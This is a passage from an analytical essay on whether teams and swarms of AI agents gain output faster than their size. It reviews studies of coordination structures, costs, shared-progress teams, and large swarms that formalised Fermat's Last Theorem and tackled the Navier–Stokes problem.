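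The study attributes the decline to coordination rather than length, and its transcripts suggest how this happens. In one philosophy question, teams of two or three stayed on the subject, but teams of four or five spent much of the conversation apologizing and praising each other while rival interpretations multiplied. In mathematics, one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows, and several agents taking turns have more difficulty keeping a single line of reasoning intact.

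The filler test rules out length alone as the explanation, but the peak itself is uncertain. Each subject had only 17 questions, which every team answered three times. The algebra scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the drop after the peak was four answers. A separate test with Llama-3.1-70B, in which agents debated instead of taking turns in a fixed order, gives some support for a peak. Its algebra score was 75% with four or five agents and 50% with six.

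*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar peak on more realistic work. The study gave teams of one, three, five and seven agents more than 80 tasks that involved operating a computer through text commands. In the team of three, one agent solved the task, one tested the solution and one summarised it. Larger teams added roles such as exploring the system beforehand and approving the final result.

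Teams of five agents did best, and teams of seven did worse partly because they ran out of time. Costs grew roughly in proportion to team size rather than with its square, probably because agents passed on short summaries instead of their full work. Each larger team also had new roles and more chances to send work back, so the peak at five may reflect the choice of roles as much as the number of agents.

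A team of agents can be slower than a single agent even when its agents run in parallel. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, a single agent that answered health questions took 36 seconds per round of conversation. A coordinated team took 205 seconds, and a team that consulted its agents in parallel took 244. Both teams called the language model a little more than twice as often as the single agent but took about six to seven times as long.

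### Superlinear speed-up in parallel computing

Parallel computers sometimes exceed the speedup Amdahl's law allows, so that five machines finish a job more than five times as fast as one.

Memory is one reason that speed can grow faster than the number of machines. Suppose a program works on 40 GB of data and each machine has 8 GB of fast memory. A single machine can keep only a fifth of the data in fast memory and must fetch the rest from a slower store. If fetching takes ten times as long as reading from fast memory, an average access takes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 units of time. Five machines can hold all the data between them, so each access takes 1 unit. Because they also work in parallel, together they are 5 × 8.2 = 41 times as fast as one machine. Once the data fits, a sixth machine adds only the usual gain from working in parallel. One machine with 40 GB of fast memory would also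 remove the bottleneck.

The other cause of superlinear speed-up is luck in a search. If a key is in drawer 51 of 100, one person who starts at drawer 1 opens 51 drawers to find it. If a second person starts at drawer 51, the pair finds the key in the first round and is 51 times as fast. When the key is equally likely to be in any drawer, one person opens 50.5 drawers on average, while a pair needs 25.5 rounds in which each person opens one drawer, an average speed-up of 1.98. Reporting only the lucky runs would make the search look superlinear.

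One machine can do the work of two by alternating between their jobs, which takes about twice as long. If two machines are much more than twice as fast as one, either the single machine was not using the best method available to it, or the pair has a resource, such as extra memory, that the single machine lacks.

### Splitting work across context windows

An agent's context window, the amount of text its model can take in at once, is limited, much like a processor's fast memory. Each agent in a team has its own window, so ten agents together can hold ten times as much text as one.

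Splitting a text can also make reading faster. A traditional language model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computing needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. Epoch AI found that the resulting delays grew roughly with the square of prompt length in the GPT models it tested, but almost linearly in the Claude models.

If the delay grows exactly quadratically with the length of the text, an agent reads a tenth of a long document in a hundredth of the time it needs for the whole. A single agent that reads the ten parts separately, clearing its context after each, therefore finishes in a tenth of the time. Ten agents that each read one part at the same time finish in a hundredth of the time. They are 100 times as fast as one agent that reads the whole document at once, but only ten times as fast as one that reads it in parts, so the speedup is superlinear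 only in the first comparison. If the delay grows linearly, splitting the document saves no time by itself, and the ten agents are at most ten times as fast in either comparison.

Five agents could produce more than five times the output of one when the material is too large for a single agent's context window. Suppose a program is five times as large as one context window, and questions about it jump unpredictably between its parts. A single agent has to reload a part each time, while five agents can each keep one part loaded. The advantage shrinks if the single agent can search for the few relevant lines, or if it can reload a part with little computation because the company running the model has stored it in processed form.

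Theory does not rule out such a gain. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* proves a result similar to the data processing inequality, but it too compares the team with an ideal decision-maker that sees everything. A real agent can't see material that doesn't fit in its context window.

Splitting information among agents can also make their decisions worse. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The test was deliberately hard for groups, and all the facts fitted easily into one context window,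 so it measures the harm from splitting information but not the possible benefit.

A fair test of the benefit of separate context windows would use material too large for one window. It would compare N agents, each holding one part, with a single agent that has the same tools, works through the same parts in turn and keeps notes. If the team reached answers of equal quality more than N times as fast, averaged over many runs, separate windows would be giving agents the kind of superlinear speed-up that combined memory gives computers.

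## Which forms of organisation improve agent teams

A team's communication structure determines how much its agents have to read and whether any of them can catch a mistake. The same agents can therefore do better or worse depending on how they are connected.

### Four ways to connect a team

Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of team.

- In an independent team, each agent works alone and sends its result to a final step that combines the results. No agent sees another's work.
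- In a centralised team, a coordinator splits up the task, sends each worker a part, reviews what comes back and may start another round. Workers have no contact with each other.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other, usually over several rounds of debate that end in a vote or agreement.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also contact each other directly.

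The number of messages grows differently in each form of organisation. Suppose a team works for three rounds and every agent sends one message per round. A coordinator sends each worker one instruction per round and gets one report back. In the hybrid team, each worker also writes to one teammate per round. Independent agents send only their final results.

| Structure | Written, 10 workers | Read, 10 workers | Written, 100 workers | Read, 100 workers |
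|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Centralised | 60 | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Decentralised | 30 | 270 | 300 | 29,700 |
| Hybrid | 90 | 90 | 900 | 900 |

Kim and colleagues count the messages agents write, whose number grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, even in a decentralised team. But each message has N−1 readers, so the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of N. A centralised team avoids this, though its coordinator becomes a bottleneck. With 100 workers, the coordinator has to read 300 reports, and the other workers never see anything it leaves out of its next instructions.

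### Gains and losses by task

The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. It uses six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which is GPT-5. Most teams had three workers. The table gives the percentage change in average success rate relative to a single agent, so +81% on the finance tasks means a rise from 35% to 63%.

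| Benchmark | Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
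| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The first version, which Kim and colleagues summarised in January 2026, had 180 combinations and lacked the two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Adding them did not change the largest gain or the largest loss, but it made teams look less useful overall because hardly any team beat a single agent on either benchmark. The evidence from these two is thin because each combination ran on only 20 tasks, and the typical margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way.

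The transcripts help explain the extremes. A finance question may need regulatory news, company filings and market data, which three agents can look up at the same time. A single agent tended to start with a broad search, then follow one source after another without covering enough of them. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything the task required. Amdahl's law predicts little benefit from extra workers on a task like this, and here messages between agents used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

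Averaged over the benchmarks, all the structures except independent teams had similar success rates. The single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, decentralised teams 47.7%, centralised teams 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. These figures probably leave out the software tasks, because the single agent's average matches the mean of the four original benchmarks. The independent teams may have done badly because their final step only joined the workers' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. A version that picked the best output might have done much better.

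It isn't clear whether the teams and the single agent had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues state that every system used about the same number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, and that centralised teams had 21.5 successes per unit of tokens, compared with 67.7 for the single agent. Their success rates were nearly equal, so those last two figures would be nearly equal too if both had used the same number of tokens. The multiples of 1.6 to 6.2 match the number of turns each system took, so they may refer to turns rather than tokens. If the teams did use more tokens, the extra computing could explain part of their gain in finance, and their losses on PlanCraft would look even worse.

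Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, by 2 to 5 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus. The differences are small for a test with 100 questions, but they suggest that a developer who can afford only a few strong agents should not automatically make one the coordinator. None of these mixed teams beat a team of only the stronger model.

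### What "error amplification" measures

The study's most widely quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 7.8-fold for decentralised teams, 5.1-fold for hybrid teams and 4.4-fold for centralised teams. The single agent failed 53% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often, and these figures therefore cannot be how many times more often a team fails than a single agent.

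The latest version separates two measures of amplification. The figures from 4.4 to 17.2 apply to the trace, the record of everything the agents did, and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates above give about 1.2 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for the other three.

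The trace-level figure for independent teams is also hard to interpret, because these agents don't communicate and the study's own error classification attributes none of their mistakes to coordination.

That classification is better evidence that a coordinator helps. In 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the setting, a single agent left out a fact it had previously established. The rate was 8% in centralised teams and 24% in independent ones. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves less often. Hybrid teams misunderstood messages or clashed over assignments in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams. Adding direct contact between workers to a hierarchy therefore seems to have caused more confusion than it resolved.

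### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a system's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They tested it on combinations left out of the fit. The first version explained 51% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.513). With all six benchmarks, this fell to 37%, or 41% when they measured a model's ability by its single-agent performance on these benchmarks.

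Two findings from the first version are also no longer statistically significant in the latest one: that more capable models brought accelerating returns, and that coordination overhead rose with the number of tools. Most of the remaining predictive power has little to do with organisation, since a regression that includes only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36% of the variance.

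Someone choosing a structure needs to know how the options rank more than the exact success rate. Kim and colleagues report that their regression picks the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For each of them, it predicted that hybrid teams would be best on BrowseComp-Plus, but a different structure was best.

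The study's main practical rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect, because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination takes as much work as before. The three newer models fit the pattern. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 34% to 48%.

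But the rule is less well supported than it appears. Single agents scored 35% and 32% on the finance and web tasks, and 63% and 57% on the office and crafting tasks. The benchmarks on which teams lost most also differ from the one on which they gained most in other ways, including how easily the work divides. The regression tests the rule directly through the interaction between the single agent's score and team size, but this interaction is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). I expect a hard task with a strict order of steps to suit a team poorly, however low the single agent's score.

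### Networks of more than a thousand agents

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. In a much earlier study, *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues (2025) built networks of over 1,000 agents from GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old.

Work flowed through these networks in one direction, without loops. An agent at each node wrote or revised a solution, and an agent on each link told the next node what to improve. The total number of agents therefore rises quickly with the number of nodes, and a fully connected network with 50 nodes has 1,225 links and 1,275 agents. Each node passed on only its revised solution, not the conversation behind it, which limited how much text each agent had to read.

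Irregular networks, with links placed at random, did better than regular ones. Qian and colleagues attributed this to shortcuts between agents that would otherwise be many steps apart, which can let a good idea reach the end of the network in fewer revisions. Rare ties between distant groups play a similar role in some of the urban network models.

As the networks grew, the quality of their solutions followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Part of such a curve can look superlinear. If output is logistic in the logarithm of N, then

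Y = L / (1 + (N₀/N)^s)

Here L is the ceiling, N₀ is the size at which output reaches half the ceiling, and s sets the steepness. The slope on logarithmic axes is

β = s(1 − Y/L)

When output is far below the ceiling, β is close to s, so growth starts out superlinear if s is above 1. It then slows until β reaches 0. The table shows this for L = 100, N₀ = 16 and s = 2.

| N | Output | Output per agent | β since the previous size |
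|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | – |
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 1.32 |
| 32 | 80.0 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 94.1 | 1.5 | 0.23 |

In this example, an experimenter who measured only teams of up to eight agents would find an exponent of about 1.85 and might forecast enormous gains for a team of a thousand. Comparing only the smallest and largest teams would give 1.19, which is close to the urban exponent for wages, but output never settles into growth at that rate. Measuring the sizes in between is necessary to see how the exponent changes as teams grow.

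Qian and colleagues measured the quality of a single solution, which has a ceiling by definition, so their result is not evidence of superlinear output, even where quality rises steeply with the number of agents. It does show that large networks of agents can keep working without breaking down.

Kim and colleagues found that performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents and then fell. The number of turns rose as team size to the power of 1.72, so doubling the team would more than triple the turns. That exponent was fitted to averages from different team structures, so part of the rise may come from comparing simple structures with complicated ones.

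### Whether teams are worth their cost

A developer who can pay for a team could instead spend the money on a better model or on letting one agent think longer. *BenchAgent* (June 2026) compared six team designs with a matched single agent and found that at most one outperformed it.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) made a similar comparison on larger tasks. Agents built 50 web applications from written specifications, and other agents then clicked through each application to test it. The teams were centralised, with a lead agent that could hand work to up to five subagents at once. Each setup ran once at medium and once at maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks.

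| Model and effort | Single agent: score, cost | Team: score, cost | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22 | 84.9%, $3.07 | +7.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82 | 90.4%, $8.54 | +1.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08 | 91.2%, $9.10 | −0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77 | 93.2%, $122 | +3.4 points |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much per application, and only the first gain was statistically significant (p = 0.005). Even that gain may be due more to the extra spending than to how the team was organised. Moving a single Sol agent from medium to maximum effort raised its score by 11.4 points. Interpolating between the scores at those two effort levels suggests that a single agent costing $3.07 would score about 83% to 85%, compared with the team's 84.9%. A single Opus agent at medium effort also beat Sol's most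 expensive team for less than half the price.

Most of the extra money paid for rereading text. Every subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its notes, and the software sends this text to the model again at each step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

Teams did not always save time either. Sol's lead agent divided the application within minutes and let the subagents work in parallel, which cut the median time at maximum effort from 38 to 28 minutes. Opus's lead usually wrote down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive groups. Its teams took 174 minutes at maximum effort, compared with 75 for a single agent. Both leads received the same short instruction, so two teams with the same formal structure can work very differently.

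### Teams that explore and check

Results are more favourable when agents can tell whether an answer is right. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied ideas from research on human organisations to 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%.

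Lattimer and colleagues argue that agents working together tend to commit to one line of reasoning too early. In their phased organisation, agents first explore alternatives, and a team then checks each promising answer. This addresses the problem found in debates between copies of a model, where agents often abandon a correct minority view.

The three results correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 solved problems. The rise from 8 to 18 is too large to be mainly luck, but each step is only five problems, so luck could explain more of it. The three designs may also have used different amounts of computing, since exploring several ideas and checking each one probably takes a lot. The 78% shows what the phased organisation can achieve, but not how much of the gain comes from its structure. Measuring that would require giving independent agents the same full computing budget.

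Lattimer and colleagues also compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, and the gap was as large as 13 percentage points. Because the number of agents stayed the same, the difference is easier to attribute to organisation.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) tested teams with no fixed structure. The teams learned from practice problems how to assign roles, when to move from one phase to the next and what each member should see. They answered 66.7% of questions correctly across five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Working alone, their strongest member scored 48.8%, or 58.7% when given as much computing as the team.

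A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any member has found one alone, would have scored 59.0%, less than the teams did. The teams must therefore have reached some correct answers that no member found alone, probably by combining or repairing partial solutions.

Across eight benchmarks, teams gained most on those where members could recognise correct reasoning once one of them had produced it. The rank correlation between this ability and the gain was 0.90. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the finding fits the earlier contrast between teams that vote and teams that can check a proof or run a program.

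Designing structures by hand may matter less if agents can learn to organise themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he once expected people to specify how agents should divide and delegate work, much as they would when building a company, but now considers organising another skill that AI can learn. Anthropic's game-building swarms give this view some support, since prescribing teams or a hierarchy hardly changed the results. But the differences that Lattimer and colleagues found suggest that current models don't yet choose the best arrangement unaided.

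### Output per agent in teams that share progress

Centralised teams raised output on tasks that split into separate parts, and decentralised teams produced smaller gains on web searches. Neither result shows whether output per agent rises as a team grows.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested this with one, three and five agents in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with six to ten levels each, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same allowance of actions per level.

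The teams were decentralised, with no roles and no coordinator. Agents posted findings, failures and scores in a shared folder. Each had to claim a different approach at the start. An agent could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it was told to keep some variation of its own.

| Agents | Games solved, independent agents | Games solved, communicating team | Solved per team member |
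|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | – | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 1.6% |

The figure for one agent follows from the game-by-game results. It took 13 independent agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five.

Output per agent therefore rose with N. The scaling exponent from one agent to five is about 1.7. If each run counts as an independent trial, the margin of error runs from roughly 1.3 to 2.2, entirely above 1. Most of the rise came from going from a single agent to a team. From three agents to five, the exponent is only about 1.1, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 1.6, so growth over that range could be linear or even sublinear.

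A simple model shows how sharing progress can have this effect. Suppose a game has L levels and each agent has a probability q of working out any one of them. An agent alone must work out every level, which has probability q^L. If agents share their solutions, a team of k passes a level whenever at least one member works it out, so

chance of solving the game = [1 − (1−q)^k]^L

With six levels and q = 0.4, the results are as follows.

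| Agents | Independent | Sharing solutions | β since the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |
| 3 | 1.2% | 23% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 96% | 0.6 |

Independent agents waste most of their discoveries, because one may pass level 3 and fail level 4 while another does the reverse. Sharing discoveries lets the team keep the best progress at every level. The gain is largest for tasks with many hard steps and ends once the team passes nearly every level, so the curve has the same shape as the logistic one.

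In this model, one agent making five fresh attempts at each level would do as well as five agents, only more slowly. Park and colleagues tested something close to this on two games by giving one agent five times the usual number of actions. On SB26, the single agent never finished, while teams of five finished 15% of the time. On LP85, it did not get past 10% at any of the stages compared, while teams finished 65% of the time. An agent that has settled on a wrong idea apparently tends to keep it, so its later attempts are less useful than those of a teammate that started differently.

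The advantage depends on having enough computing. Five agents sharing one agent's normal computing allowance did worse than a single agent with the same allowance. The advantage also depends on feedback about whether a method works. Clearing a level proves that it does, so teammates can adopt it safely. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better, a team of two did no better than two independent attempts.

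Teams had a similar advantage outside games on tasks with a clear score. One task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents, which used the same total number of agent-hours, scored 0.883. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most others, but its program was slow and hardly raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to use. A third extended it to count contact with the sides of the rectangle.

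Another task was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or higher. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents reduced it to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. These results show that sharing can raise the quality of the best solution, but each comes from too few team sizes to estimate an exponent.

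The gain in the games looks smaller when measured against tokens. Teams of three wrote about 8 million output tokens and teams of five about 24 million, but the share of games solved rose by a factor of only 1.7, an exponent of about 0.5. This may be partly because the allowance is per level, so a team that gets further is also allowed to do more. Teams were still more efficient than independent agents, which needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many output tokens to match them. But these figures exclude the tokens agents read, which accounted for most of the extra cost in the Vals AI comparison.

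The superlinear result also depends on only a few games. Teams of five solved just four of the 25, and two of those, FT09 and LP85, supplied most of the successes. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so a team of them would have little left to gain. Park and colleagues' study is the only one of team structure discussed here in which output per agent clearly rose with the number of agents, and they warn that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

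## What large agent swarms have produced

Swarms of 45 to 10,000 agents have found hundreds of software vulnerabilities, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. They are far larger than the five-agent teams in which Park and colleagues saw output per agent rise. But the companies that ran them were trying to get results rather than measure the scaling exponent, so these runs usually differ in much more than team size.

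### The search for software vulnerabilities

The clearest apparent case of superlinear output is Anthropic's vulnerability search. A swarm of 45 agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found 12.7 times as many vulnerabilities with 4.2 times as many tokens, so output appears to grow as token use raised to the power of about 1.8.

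The swarm's agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each one was valid and new, so repeated reports of the same flaw should not have inflated the total.

However, the figure of 1.8 compares two methods, not two team sizes, because the swarm had 45 agents throughout. In the core directories alone, where the independent agents had to search, the swarm had about 133 finds, which lowers the exponent to 1.3. Chance could explain the remaining excess over 1.0. The independent agents' 21 finds have a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 32, and with 32 finds the exponent would be 1.0.

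Comparing the two methods at the same number of tokens is more informative. At its roughly constant rate, the swarm would have found about 64 vulnerabilities with its first 6.5 million tokens. About 32 of those would have been in the core directories, compared with 21 for the independent agents. This comparison understates the swarm's efficiency in the core directories, because the 6.5 million tokens include some that the swarm spent elsewhere. The swarm may therefore have been somewhat more efficient, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

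Some evidence still suggests that working together helped. The swarm's agents built themselves tools, specialised in particular types of vulnerability, and could move to wherever they were finding the most vulnerabilities. Cooperation could have made them more productive even if the rate of discovery stayed constant during the run, because they presumably found the easiest vulnerabilities first, which would have slowed them down later. Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to outperform uncoordinated search in the future.

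Anthropic also calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 finds in common. But those 12 were more than half of the independent agents' finds, so the independent agents would have added only nine vulnerabilities to the swarm's 266.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities remained. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. By the same logic, if the swarm found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, it had found about 57% of all those in the core directories. The total would be about 230, with roughly 100 still to find. These estimates are probably too low, since the swarm and the independent agents were both likely to find the easy vulnerabilities. The swarm was therefore not close to running out of vulnerabilities to find, which fits its steady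 rate of discovery.

The model may matter more than the method. A swarm with the same set-up found only 41 vulnerabilities when it ran on Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview, although the two swarms may have used different numbers of tokens.

*Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), a Le Fil IA article written by AI agents, describes another Anthropic test, in which 70 bugs were hidden in a body of code. A single agent found at most 27 of them, while a lead agent that divided the work among subagents consistently found 66. The gain is large, but 66 is close to the maximum of 70, and two data points can't show how output grows with the number of agents.

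### How agents shared the work on Fermat's Last Theorem

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Agents that formalise a long proof need each other's results because each theorem depends on others, whereas agents that hunt for bugs can ignore each other's results without much harm.

Anthropic's first formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem ran from 7 to 17 August 2026, and the company published it in September. Claude's early attempts made some progress but failed. Anthropic says the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University for formalising mathematics.

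*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform divides a proof. Suppose an agent wants to prove theorem A and sees that it would follow from B and C. The agent submits a proof of A that assumes B and C. The platform checks this proof and adds B and C to a shared graph as open problems. Other agents can then work on B or C without reading the proof of A. Once both are proved, the platform marks A as proved too. On the evening of the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform had marked the statements that depended on it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

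The graph reduces duplicated work because every agent can see which statements are open and which are proved. It also gives each statement a single official wording. Without one, several agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, and a proof that relies on one version can't use another. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for an existing result before writing a new one. No one can edit a statement after publication, which protects the proofs that already rely on it.

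Agents also checked each other's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a reviewer approved a false lemma on the last day. Copies of one model can share mistakes, but another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

Agents still duplicated each other's work despite the graph. They also wrote about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their own proof files, where others could not easily reuse them. After the run, Claude estimated that two in five theorem statements in these files exactly matched one in another file, and that about a fifth of all lines were copies. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

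The first run also sped up as it went on. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and 29,511 by the end, so their rate rose from roughly 1,000 a day at the start to 4,000 a day in the last five days. Earlier theorems may have made later ones easier, or the growing graph may have offered more open statements to work on at once. This is growth over time, not with team size, and the later theorems may have been smaller. But it suggests that a shared stock of results can make agents more productive, which is one way output could grow faster than the number of agents.

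### A thousand agents and a shared database

For its second formalisation, Anthropic used 1,000 agents without Prove2Me or direction from a researcher. According to Martin, a lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. Each agent worked in its own monitored sandbox, a virtual machine with no internet access. Earlier attempts had put all the agents on one machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

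The agents used a shared SQL database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. If two agents try to claim the same task at the same moment, such a database can accept one claim and reject the other. In the coding experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, by contrast, three agents all claimed the same function.

A database can also reduce how much agents have to read. If each of 1,000 agents sent one update to all the others, they would have to read 999,000 messages in total. With a database, each agent writes its update once, and the others look it up only if they need it.

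### Why the second formalisation was faster

The second run took about a ninth of the time, but team size was only one of many differences.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
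| Lean code | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Starting material | Statement of the theorem, public Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas, a one-sentence outline, a public Lean library |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | SQL database and shared code repository |
| Human direction | Occasional | None |

Even if team size caused the entire speed-up, speed grew more slowly than the number of agents. If "dozens" means 50, the second team was 20 times as large but only 9.2 times as fast, so speed grew as team size to the power of 0.74. That exponent stays below 1 unless the first team had more than about 108 agents.

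The newer model probably explains part of the difference, since a more capable model can make fewer failed attempts and write shorter proofs. The starting material must also have helped. The first team had to work out which intermediate results it needed and how to define the objects in them, while the second team received 59 milestones and the definitions they used. The 47 lemmas are few compared with 29,511 theorems, but a supplied lemma saves more than its own proof, because the agents no longer need the results beneath it in the graph. The second run therefore started with part of the first run's work already done, and its token count doesn't include that work. Losing the researcher's guidance would, if anything, have made the second run harder.

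Many of the 1,000 agents may have had little to do for part of the run. Each wrote about 70,000 tokens an hour on average, compared with about 450,000 for each agent on the first team, if that team had 50 agents. Waiting for tasks would explain the difference, but so would slower proof checking or more time spent reading.

To isolate the effect of team size, Anthropic could repeat the second run using 50 agents with the same model, starting material and tools. If speed grew linearly with team size, the 50 agents would take 20 times as long, or about 24 days. If they took longer, that would mean speed grew faster than team size.

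Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report a comparison in which output rose much less than the number of agents. An earlier swarm of 30,000 agents formalised a textbook on algebraic combinatorics in 7 days, producing 130,000 lines of Lean. Six agents on Prove2Me formalised a different textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. The swarm had 5,000 times as many agents but wrote only 1.6 times as many lines a day. If daily output is modelled as a power of the number of agents, these figures give an exponent of about 0.06.

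This comparison is no better than the one that gave 1.8 for the vulnerability search, because the 30,000 agents ran on Opus 4.5, the six used newer models, and the books differed in difficulty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools. They also identify a plausible bottleneck in large swarms. When all the agents work on one body of code, every change has to pass through a single queue, and changing one file can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. In Gunther's law, waiting for a shared resource like this queue raises σ, which limits the speed-up however many agents join.

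### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's swarm proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, speeds in a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once, on an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and formalising the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

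Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If the winning group produced all of these, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or roughly three an hour. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents probably spent most of their effort on their own work. If each message went to only one agent, at most about 5% of the group's 50 million possible pairs of agents were in contact.

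The large number of agents let OpenAI try many approaches at once. It asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. OpenAI also encouraged the groups to explore different ideas.

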